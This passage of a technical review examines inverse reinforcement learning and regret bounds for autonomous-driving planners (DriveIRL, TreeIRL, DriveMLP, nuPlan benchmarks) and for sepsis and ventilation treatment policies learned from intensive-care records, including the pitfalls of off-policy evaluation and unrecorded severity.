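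These figures measure whether the predicted route matches the driver's, so a route that differs by one street counts as a failure, even if the driver would have liked it just as much. The trips also come from people who had navigation switched on, so some of their choices probably reflect routes the app had already suggested. An adjustment for one road segment gives no information about a new road, unlike the taxi model's preferences for types of road.

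### Designing a planner for traffic

In traffic, the planner chooses a trajectory, meaning the car's position and speed over the next several seconds. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveIRL, which does this in five steps and repeats them as the car moves.

1. Describe the state: the car's own motion, the type, position and speed of other road users, the map, the intended route and the past second of history.
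2. Generate 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, with accelerations from a hard brake (−5 m/s²) to a moderate increase in speed (1.5 m/s²).
3. Discard unsafe candidates. The check assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes firmly, while other vehicles brake hard. The gap ahead must never fall below 1.5 metres.
4. Compute the features of each remaining candidate. These include time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, compliance with the speed limit, sideways acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.
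5. Score the candidates with a neural network and follow the best one.

The network learns its scores from 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. Training applies the maximum-entropy formula only over the candidates. Because there are only about 100 trajectories to compare, training doesn't need to solve a planning problem after every change to the reward. The human's exact trajectory usually isn't among the candidates, so training treats the closest safe candidate as the demonstrated one.

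The choice of features strongly affects safety. Without time to collision, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

Choosing from a list of candidate plans also causes a loss that no reward can remove. On six-second plans, the human driver had an average comfort score of 0.962, the candidate closest to the human's trajectory scored 0.880, and DriveIRL's choice scored 0.851. The list accounts for 0.082 of the total gap of 0.111, and the learned reward accounts for the other 0.029. A regret bound relative to the driver has to cover both parts.

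### Closed-loop testing

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with the human's trajectory in each recorded situation. It can miss compounding errors, because the car always returns to the recorded state. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's output, so each action changes the situations that come next.

The standard closed-loop benchmark is nuPlan, which combines a simulator with about 1,500 hours of human driving from four cities. According to *CarPlanner* (2025), each test lasts 15 seconds, and the simulator calls the planner ten times a second. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

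Replayed vehicles can't react to the planner. If the planner drives 1 m/s slower than the recorded car, it is 15 metres behind that car's position at the end of the test. A replayed vehicle that was following 12 metres behind will have driven into it by then.

nuPlan reduces each test to a single score. According to *CaRL* (2025), the score weights progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, and then applies penalties as multipliers. A planner that gets no credit for speed but is otherwise perfect can still score 75 out of 100. The benchmark therefore fixes the reward weights, while a regret bound has to cover every weighting in the class.

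The test results for DriveIRL show how much this matters. If the true reward for a trip is a weighted average of safety, comfort and progress, with unknown non-negative weights that sum to 1, the worst-case regret relative to the human driver is the largest shortfall on any of the three scores.

| | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0 |
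| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.916 | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.154 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.930 | 0.815 | 0.971 | 0.169 |
| IDM | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.987 | 0.109 |
| Constant speed | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 0.331 |

On this measure, the hand-written IDM formula does best, although it is less safe than DriveIRL. If safety must have at least two-thirds of the weight, the worst-case regret of DriveIRL with its filter falls to 0.103, slightly below IDM's. The comfort scores also make DriveIRL look worse than it is, because the simulator moves the car directly along its planned path, which exaggerates jerk.

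A designer could use these scores to certify a bound on regret in the simulator. If the 3,000 test scenarios were independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.052 for sampling error, so the regret of DriveIRL with its filter is at most 0.22 with 95% confidence. Phan-Minh and colleagues don't calculate this bound, and it would apply only to replayed traffic like that in the test.

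Changing how other vehicles behave can change the ranking of planners. *CarPlanner* lists scores above 90 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates several proposals and picks the best. *CaRL* notes that PDM-Closed judges its proposals by a metric similar to nuPlan's. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the simple reactive traffic with more realistic vehicles. In this version, rule-based planners lost their advantage and learned planners improved.

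### Which assumptions hold on the road

Some of the assumptions behind a regret bound are reasonable for driving. Engineers know how their own car responds to steering and braking. If a company records demonstrations and deploys the car on the same roads at the same times of day, the start states are also likely to be similar.

The theory can handle other drivers' reactions by including them in the dynamics. But nobody has an accurate model of these reactions, and replayed traffic leaves them out. They may also change after deployment. If drivers learn that a self-driving car always yields, they may cut in front of it more often than they did in the recordings.

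Rare events may be missing from the data, and even a valid bound on average regret may allow too many of them. An event that occurs once in 10,000 hours has an 86% chance of being absent from 1,500 hours of driving. If a collision reduces a trip's safety score from 1 to 0, the certificate of 0.22 allows a collision on more than a fifth of trips.

The recordings also don't show what the driver was paying attention to. Suppose a driver looks at a road sign and brakes late. The log shows only that the car came close to the vehicle ahead, so IRL may infer that the driver is comfortable with short gaps. A log can also contain reactions to events that the planner couldn't have predicted, such as a traffic light turning green several seconds later. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee et al., 2025) reduces this problem by giving less weight to the later parts of each recorded trajectory when training the reward.

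### Road tests of learned rewards

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip with a human ready to take over. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the human took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the human took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to compare the two versions.

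TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's learned scoring but generates better candidate trajectories. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and spends more time on promising ones. The search optimises a hand-written reward with large penalties for collisions and small gaps. It then passes 100 trajectories to the learned reward, trained on 1,360 hours of driving, which picks the most human-like one. Collision avoidance therefore comes mostly from the hand-written reward, and the learned reward refines the behaviour. The search controls only speed along a lane, so the tests don't cover decisions such as when to change lanes.

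Tomov and colleagues compared four planners in simulation and on public roads in Las Vegas.

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, difficult cut-ins: collisions per test | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Detailed simulator: front collisions per test | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Road: miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Road: miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
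| Road: miles per report of jerky driving | 2.83 | 6.43 | 2.20 | 13.42 |
| Road: miles per sharp tap of the brakes | 1.08 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The comparison between TreeIRL and tree search alone is the best evidence for the learned reward, because the two planners share the same search and trajectory-smoothing software. TreeIRL went 2.3 times as far between safety takeovers. Each planner had about 15 takeovers, so a rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.1 to 4.8 if the takeovers were independent. The evidence on comfort is mixed. Test staff reported jerky driving much less often with TreeIRL, but the car's logs recorded sharp braking taps at almost the same rate for both planners.

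The simulations poorly predicted how large the differences on the road would be. TreeIRL had 0.03 front collisions per detailed simulation and DriveIRL had 0.05, yet on the road TreeIRL went 12.5 times as far as DriveIRL between safety takeovers. Part of the difference comes from human judgement. When Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers again, they found that many were not needed to prevent a collision. They argue that takeovers are still a useful measure because they reflect how safe the ride feels to a passenger.

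In 268 miles, TreeIRL also had no takeovers caused by another vehicle cutting in. But with 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about one per 90 miles on similar roads and in similar traffic.

### Learning from takeovers

A takeover also provides data for training. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposes Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which learns both from when a human takes over and from when they don't. It assumes that a human supervisor lets the car drive as long as its behaviour is good enough, so each recording constrains the action-value function, the expected return from taking an action in a given state.

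- While the human doesn't intervene, the car's actions have a value above some threshold.
- When the human takes over, the car has reached a state where the value is below the threshold.
- During the takeover, the human's actions are close to the best available.

EIL adds the new constraints to all the earlier ones, updates the value function and lets the car drive again. HG-DAgger, by contrast, trains only on the actions the human takes during interventions. EIL doesn't require the designer to infer a full reward or the human to label every state. In tests with a simulated car and a real robot, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human control, or about one minute of driving.

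EIL depends on the supervisor's attention. At 15 m/s, a supervisor who reacts one second late has implicitly approved 15 metres of bad driving. Cautious supervisors create the opposite error. Many of the takeovers in the TreeIRL tests would teach EIL to avoid situations that were uncomfortable but wouldn't have caused a crash. This is reasonable if the designer wants passengers to feel safe, but the learned values then measure something other than collision risk.

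### Rewarding closeness to the recorded car

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, avoid inferring a reward altogether. They train a small neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator with replayed traffic. At each step, the car earns

0.7 × exp(−d/(3m)) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δv|/4).

Here d is the distance between the car and the human driver's recorded position at that moment, m is how far the recorded car moved in that step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in m/s. A car that follows the recording exactly earns 1. A car that is 3 m away and 4 m/s too slow earns 0.37. The simulation stops with a penalty of −1 if the car leaves the road, hits something, or its speed differs too much from the recorded speed.

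This method combines imitation with reinforcement learning, because the target comes from a demonstration but the network trains on the consequences of its own actions. Canevaro and colleagues compared it with three other ways of training the same network, including AIRL, an adversarial IRL method related to GAIL. They tested all four in Highway-env, a simple highway simulator, and on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan tests.

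| Training method | Highway-env: trips that ended in a crash or off the road | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 48.7% | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| AIRL | 9.3% | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Cloning alternated with reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Closeness to the recording | 7.3% | 90.38 | 86.51 |

In the simple simulator, AIRL and the fixed reward differed by no more than the variation between runs. On nuPlan, AIRL did far worse than the fixed reward, so results in the simple simulator were a poor predictor of results on this harder benchmark.

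The method's lead over a stronger imitation planner is much smaller than its 54-point gain over cloning. Flow Planner, a larger model trained on recordings, scores 83.31 in reactive traffic, only 3.2 points below DriveMLP, and does better on 335 unusual scenarios (61.82 against 58.43). DriveMLP's clearest advantage is in recovering from errors. With substantial noise added to the controls, it kept a reactive score above 82, while Diffusion Planner, another imitation planner, fell to nearly 40.

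The conditions for stopping a simulation matter a great deal in Canevaro and colleagues' method, although the researchers present their reward as free of hand-written traffic rules. Without the collision condition, the reactive score falls from 86.51 to 79.14, and without the off-road condition it falls to 78.67. The researchers regard these conditions as limits on where the recording is a valid guide, but the network also learns from them to avoid crashes.

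A fixed target also passes on the human driver's bad habits. In one scenario from *Plan-R1* (2025), two planners trained only on demonstrations copied a driver who was speeding. Plan-R1, which adds reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, stayed within the limit. The two planners may have had little regret relative to that driver, but a company wouldn't want its cars to speed.

If we also assume that no allowed reward changes by more than L for each metre between the car and the recording, then in replayed traffic the average regret per step is at most L times the average distance. This bound is unhelpful near a pedestrian, where L must be very large because half a metre can separate a safe pass from a collision. Canevaro and colleagues discuss the existing bounds for cloning and DAgger and argue that their method has an advantage similar to DAgger's, but they don't derive a regret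 bound for it.

### Is inverse reinforcement learning too expensive for nuPlan?

Canevaro and colleagues also claim that maximum-entropy IRL and similar methods are "computationally prohibitive at the scale of nuPlan". Their experiment only partly supports this, because AIRL completed the same 100 million training steps as DriveMLP, although it was unstable and scored poorly.

DriveIRL is a more direct counterexample, because it applied maximum-entropy IRL to 556 hours of nuPlan data. Training and testing took about 20 hours on 64 GPUs, or 1,280 GPU-hours, while DriveMLP needed about 112 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU. IRL used more compute, but still an amount a company could afford. Canevaro and colleagues themselves list another nuPlan planner that learns a reward model, RITP, although they note that its performance depends heavily on rule-based corrections.

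The claim is more plausible for methods that have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem whenever the reward changes. DriveIRL and TreeIRL avoid that step by scoring a short list of candidate trajectories. But Tomov and colleagues tested TreeIRL on their own set of 7,051 nuPlan scenarios instead of Val14, so we can't tell from its results whether it drives better than DriveMLP.

Some recent work uses "reward model" to mean something other than a model of a driver's inferred preferences. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model on nuPlan data and uses its output as the reward for reinforcement learning. In one of its tests, that output is a prediction of the benchmark's own driving score. The paper reports that the model also worked as a reward in a different simulator without further training. This could reduce the resources needed to train planners, but it doesn't show how human drivers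 trade off comfort against progress.

### Regret bounds and road tests

Neither the planners tested on public roads in these studies nor the Google Maps model has a regret bound. Methods with bounds have mostly been tested in simple simulators.

| Method | Theoretical guarantee | Toy or simple simulator | Closed-loop benchmark | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Regret bound | Highway driving | — | — |
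| ROIL | Regret bound | Driving simulator, with no results in the paper's main figures | — | — |
| Brown and Niekum's certificates | Limit on loss, given a prior and a choice model | Highway driving | — | — |
| EIL | Performance guarantees from online learning | Simulated car | — | Robot car |
| DriveMLP | None of its own | Highway-env | nuPlan | — |
| DriveIRL | None | — | Replayed nuPlan data | Public roads |
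| TreeIRL | None | — | nuPlan | Public roads |
| Google Maps model | None | — | — | Route recommendations |

EIL comes closest to combining a guarantee with a physical test, but teaching a robot to avoid collisions is much simpler than teaching a car to drive in city traffic. For a car on public roads, a designer could bound regret over a declared set of measured features, as in the calculation for DriveIRL. The designer would need trips by the human driver and the planner under comparable conditions, and the bound would cover only the roads, traffic and types of event that those trips represent.

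## Applying the methods to clinical decisions

Intensive care has no accurate simulator of a critically ill patient, and doctors can't ethically try out an unproven policy on real patients. Researchers therefore learn a policy from past patients' records and use other records to estimate how well it would do. In driving, by contrast, engineers can let a planner fail in a simulator and then test it on the road with a supervisor ready to take over.

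Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, cite an estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017, almost a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Clinicians give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, to raise blood pressure. They have no universally agreed rule for how much of each to give at each stage.

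### From hospital records to a policy

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) works through a typical pipeline using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Sun and Tang set the reward by hand, so the fourth step below comes from Yu and Huang, who infer it.

1. Select the patients. Sun and Tang used 18,377 stays and followed each from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it.
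2. Divide each stay into time steps, usually of four hours, and build a state for each step. One set of readings doesn't show whether a patient is improving, so a neural network compresses the whole history of 38 variables into 128 numbers.
3. Define the actions. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 combinations.
4. Infer a reward. Yu and Huang use a weighted sum of changes in measurements such as blood pressure. Bayesian IRL adjusts the weights to make the clinicians' recorded choices more probable.
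5. Compute a policy. Sun and Tang use an algorithm that ignores any action clinicians rarely chose in similar states, which serves the same purpose as pessimism.
6. Estimate the policy's performance on records kept out of training.

The first step alone can change the problem considerably. In Sun and Tang's cohort, 5.9% of patients died, compared with 14.5% in Yu and Huang's, although both studies selected sepsis patients from the same database.

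### What a bound against clinicians would mean

Suppose this pipeline came with a proof that regret relative to the clinicians is at most 0.02 under the inferred reward. If that reward is based on blood pressure and lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, the learned policy would score at most 0.02 below recorded practice. It might still save fewer lives, because the reward may give little weight to whatever determines survival.

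A designer who wants a bound on survival can make survival a feature, worth 1 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The usual class of weighted rewards then includes one that puts all its weight on survival. A worst-case regret of 0.02 over that class would mean that the survival rate under the learned policy is at most 2 percentage points below the rate under the clinicians. This would not guarantee any improvement on current practice. To prove the bound, the designer would also have to know the survival rate under a policy that nobody has used.

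### When severity is missing from the record

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are severely ill in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but nobody records. A drug reduces mortality by a fifth in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Did not receive it | 50 | 400 | 450 |
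| Mortality with the drug | 40% | 8% | 34.2% |
| Mortality without it | 50% | 10% | 14.4% |

In the last column, the treated patients die more than twice as often as the untreated ones. A model without the severity variable therefore predicts that the drug is harmful, and IRL has to fit a reward to clinicians' decisions to give it to 55% of patients. If survival is the only feature, the usual Boltzmann choice model fits a negative weight, which implies that the clinicians slightly preferred their patients to die. If the designer requires a positive weight on survival, the reward can fit the choices only by also including a positive term for giving the drug, whatever the outcome. Both rewards reflect how ill the treated patients were rather than how much the drug helped them.

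When the record includes severity, the reward fitted to the same choices has a large positive weight on survival and a penalty for giving the drug. The two balance when the drug lowers mortality by about 5 percentage points. The drug lowers mortality by 10 points in severe cases and 2 in mild ones, so the fitted reward explains why doctors treat mostly severe cases.

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, address the part of this problem that can be solved from the data. They define the reward for an action as a weighted sum of its expected outcomes, given the patient's history. For a cancer patient, the outcomes might be tumour volume and side effects, and a larger weight on tumour volume would indicate a doctor who treats more aggressively. Past readings influence both the treatment and the outcome, so ordinary supervised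 learning would mispredict the effects of untried treatments. They use a model that corrects for this bias, for example by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their history. They also use the model's predictions to estimate the feature expectations of new policies.

The correction requires that every action have some chance of being chosen at each step, and that the record include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The example above breaks the second condition. Bica and colleagues demonstrate the method in real and simulated medical settings, but fitting a model to the records can't rule out a missing variable of this kind.

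### When clinicians differ from one another

A hospital's records combine the decisions of many doctors. If half give fluids early and the others prefer vasopressors, a single reward fitted to all the records may describe neither group. The methods for learning from several imperfect demonstrators require a declared skill level for each one, which hospital records don't include.

Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), develops methods that allow for more than one reward. EM-EDM sorts the demonstrations into groups with different rewards and learns a policy for each group. THEMES also divides each demonstration into stretches, so the reward can change as the situation does. On three clinical datasets and one from education, THEMES did better than methods that assume one fixed reward.

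Two other methods, HALIDE and CCHAL, use demonstrations of mixed quality. Islam found that adding poorer demonstrations made performance worse when they were unranked, but that they became useful once ranked. CCHAL also estimates how much each decision contributed to the quality of the whole trajectory.

Ranking demonstrations by patient outcomes is risky in medicine. In the example above, a doctor who gives the drug only to severe cases loses 40% of them, while an equally skilled colleague who gives it only to mild cases loses 8%. An algorithm that ranks their records by survival would learn mainly from the second doctor. The ranking would have to adjust for severity, which again requires the record to include it.

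### Evaluating a policy without trying it on patients

The simplest way to evaluate a learned policy from old records is to find patients who received exactly the treatment it recommends, but few patients qualify. Suppose the policy is deterministic and has an 80% chance of agreeing with the clinicians at each step, independently of the other steps. Out of 1,000 records, about 107 would match it throughout 10 decisions (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), and only about 12 would match throughout 20.

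Twelve patients are too few to estimate survival precisely. If the policy is no better than the clinicians and mortality is 5.9%, there is a 48% chance that all 12 survived, which would give an estimated survival rate of 100%.

Importance sampling also handles policies that choose at random. It gives each record the weight

w = product over its steps of (learned policy's probability of the recorded action) / (clinicians' probability of it).

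The weighted average of the patients' outcomes estimates the policy's return. The designer has to estimate the clinicians' probabilities too, for example from the treatments of patients in similar states. A common measure of how much data supports the answer is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is 12 if 12 records have equal weight and the others have none. Sun and Tang increase it by having the evaluated policy use the clinicians' action probabilities 10% of the time, so that one disagreement no longer reduces a record's weight to zero. In the example, this raises the effective sample sizes from 107 and 12 to about 158 and 25, but the estimate then describes the blended policy, not the deterministic one. Sun and Tang also cap very large weights, which stabilizes the estimate but adds some bias.

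Choosing the policy with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Among Sun and Tang's candidates, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew, so the policies that looked best tended to have the least evidence behind them. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size, which they had to choose by hand.

A large effective sample size doesn't correct for missing information. In the table above, 550 records match a policy of always giving the drug, and 34.2% of those patients died. The other 450 match a policy of never giving it, and 14.4% of those patients died, so the evaluation favours withholding the drug. But mortality would actually be 24% if everyone received the drug and 30% if no one did. The missing variable that reversed the sign of the reward also reverses the ranking of the policies.

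Other estimators have similar limits. Doubly robust methods combine importance weights with a model of the policy's value, which reduces variance if the model is good. Yu and Huang propose a variant that reduces variance further. But their bound on its bias is the number of steps times the largest reward per step, which is as large as the highest return any policy could achieve.

Some studies instead look at how mortality varies with the gap between recommended and actual doses. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), a review, describes an influential sepsis study in which mortality was lowest when the two doses matched. But a harmful policy of never giving the drug would also pass this test, because the patients who didn't receive it were mostly mild cases.

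### How the time step changes the answer

The length of a time step changes the actions and the amount of usable data. Sun and Tang define fluid levels by the average rate over a step. Suppose a patient receives 600 mL in the first hour and nothing more for the next seven. With one-hour steps, the first action is level 4, the highest. With steps of two, four and eight hours, it is level 3, 2 and 1 respectively. A policy learned with eight-hour steps can't distinguish this rapid infusion from a slow drip.

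Nearly all earlier sepsis studies used four-hour steps, following a well-known 2018 paper. Sun and Tang compared four step lengths on the same patients with the same pipeline. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's score is its estimated survival rate in percent. The clinicians' score is 94.09. The table shows policies trained with a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour, each evaluated at its own step length.

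| Time step | Decisions in 80 hours | Estimated score (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

Policies with shorter time steps score higher, but less data supports their scores because a policy that decides more often has more chances to disagree with the clinicians. The test set has about 2,750 stays, so the effective sample size for the hourly estimate is less than 2% of the test set. All four intervals include the clinicians' score.

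Sun and Tang also selected policies by evaluating them on data divided into time steps of a different length from those used in training. Among the policies trained with four-hour steps, the one selected for hourly data scored 97.6 on that data, and the one selected for two-hourly data scored 91.4. This difference is larger than any improvement over clinicians in the table. They conclude that policies trained with one- or two-hour steps performed best and most consistently overall. They warn that the learned policies' treatments differ substantially from the clinicians', which may limit their clinical use.

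These sample sizes are far too small for a useful certificate. If we treat the effective sample size as a number of independent patients, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence allows the true survival rate to be up to 18 percentage points below the hourly estimate and up to 7 points below the eight-hour one. Even a 7-point drop would more than double mortality in this cohort.

### Inferring what intensive-care clinicians value

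Few clinical studies infer the reward. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2022), a literature review, found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, and only two of them used IRL. All six used data from US hospitals.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when to take patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into ten-minute steps, with 13 state variables and eight actions. The reward had seven components, including stable vital signs, successful removal from the ventilator and time spent on it. The study excluded patients who died in hospital, so its reward can't show how clinicians weighed the risk of death.

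They first tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which did not converge. They attribute this to features that depended on how long patients stayed, which varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of treatment. Bayesian IRL did converge, and they compared its policy with others computed from fixed weights.

| Reward weights | Agreement with clinicians | Ventilation only | Sedation only |
|---|---|---|---|
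| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Three random choices | 14.1–23.5% | 34.9–45.7% | 39.1–54.1% |

The 99.7% agreement on ventilation is less impressive than it looks. The test records average about 1,060 steps per admission. If a patient goes on and off the ventilator once, a rule that repeats the current setting would be correct about 99.8% of the time.

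The inferred weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, while the equal-weight policy gave each component 0.14, yet the two policies agreed with clinicians almost equally often. The recorded choices are therefore weak evidence about the weights. Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that doctors prioritise keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The second conclusion needs particular care because their printed formula adds the largest weight as a reward for staying on the ventilator, not as a penalty. If the formula is correct, the inferred reward favours keeping patients ventilated, which could be because sicker patients stay on ventilators longer.

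Another obstacle to using Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in medicine is that nobody can run its candidate policies on patients to measure the policies' feature expectations. In *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) train a neural network to estimate these expectations from recorded transitions. For each state and action, the network predicts the current features plus the discounted features that would follow under the candidate policy.

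These estimates are badly biased if the new policy reaches states that the clinicians' records don't cover. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a policy that imitates the clinicians instead of a random one. The network that learns this first policy also predicts the patient's next state, and the reward uses its internal representation as features. On three standard control tasks, their method performed almost as well as the demonstrator with about a tenth of the data that earlier methods needed. They also applied it to vasopressor dosing in sepsis. However, starting with a policy close to the clinicians' doesn't ensure that later policies stay close, and features taken from a neural network are hard for a doctor to interpret.

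Yu and Huang's sepsis study used data from 14,012 patients, divided into hourly steps. They combined measures from clinical guidelines with two that best predicted death in their data, blood oxygen level and clotting time. Estimated mortality under the learned policies depended strongly on which measures the reward included.

| Measures in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded treatment | 14.5% |
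| Organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All of the above | 12.2% |

Yu and Huang highlight the reduction in mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%, but this is the best result from seven reward designs, whose results range over almost 6 points. They also calculated mortality indirectly. They estimated the value of each recorded state and treatment, worked out how mortality varied with that value, and read each policy's mortality off the resulting curve. The curve may mainly show that healthier patients have higher values and die less often. It doesn't establish that a treatment that raises the estimated value also prevents deaths.

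The learned policies generally gave 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the clinicians. A difference this large raises doubts about whether the inferred rewards explain the clinicians' practice. A policy could easily have negative regret relative to the clinicians under a reward they were not trying to maximise.

### Learning from discharge summaries

Clinicians also write down how they think a patient's treatment went. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from these judgements instead of from the clinicians' actions, which avoids assuming that the recorded treatment was close to optimal. The study used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database.

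1. A large language model reads each discharge summary and scores the patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rates how relevant the summary is to sepsis treatment.
2. The program forms pairs of patients with different scores.
3. A neural network learns a reward whose total is higher for the better-scored patient in each pair. Pairs count for more if their scores differ widely and both summaries are relevant.
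4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy for this reward.

Three clinicians independently scored 150 summaries, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. After adjustment for age, illness scores and other recorded measures, patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from the resulting policy had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Their odds of death were about 60% higher, and policies trained on mortality gave almost the same figure. The associations were in the same direction but smaller in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

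Tan and colleagues state that these are associations, not causal effects. Severity could explain part of them, because patients who need little treatment tend to recover well and have favourable summaries. The learned reward could then penalise treatment itself. It does consistently penalise higher doses for less severely ill patients. The extra treatment might have been unnecessary, or the patients who received it might have been sicker in unrecorded ways.

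As a check, Tan and colleagues tested a random policy, which showed only weak or inconsistent associations with the outcomes. A policy that always recommends minimal treatment would be a stricter comparison, because sicker patients' treatment would tend to differ from it more. They also found that patients whose treatment differed from the learned policy received more drugs, but this result is hard to avoid when the policy often recommends very little.

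Other methods do not use clinicians' judgements of individual patients. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) have a language model write candidate reward functions and select among them by how well they correlate with survival, treatment efficiency and how recent the measurements are. They point out that nobody can verify a clinical reward by trying it out. Even if a policy had bounded regret relative to clinicians under such a reward, it might not respect the clinicians' own priorities.

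### Tests on future patients

None of the clinical studies described here reports a prospective test, in which researchers fix a policy and then observe how new patients do when it guides their treatment. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* (2022), an editorial, makes the same criticism of another sepsis algorithm. Patients who received close to the fluid volume it recommended had the lowest mortality, but without a prospective study the algorithm's clinical usefulness remained limited.

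Islam tested apprenticeship learning live, but in a classroom. Students using a probability tutor chose how to work on each problem, and a policy learned from earlier students intervened only when its choice differed from theirs. These students scored significantly higher on the final test than students whose tutor gave no adaptive guidance. This shows that a policy learned entirely from records can help people in live use. The risk is greater in intensive care, though, where a bad recommendation can kill a patient rather than waste some of a student's time.
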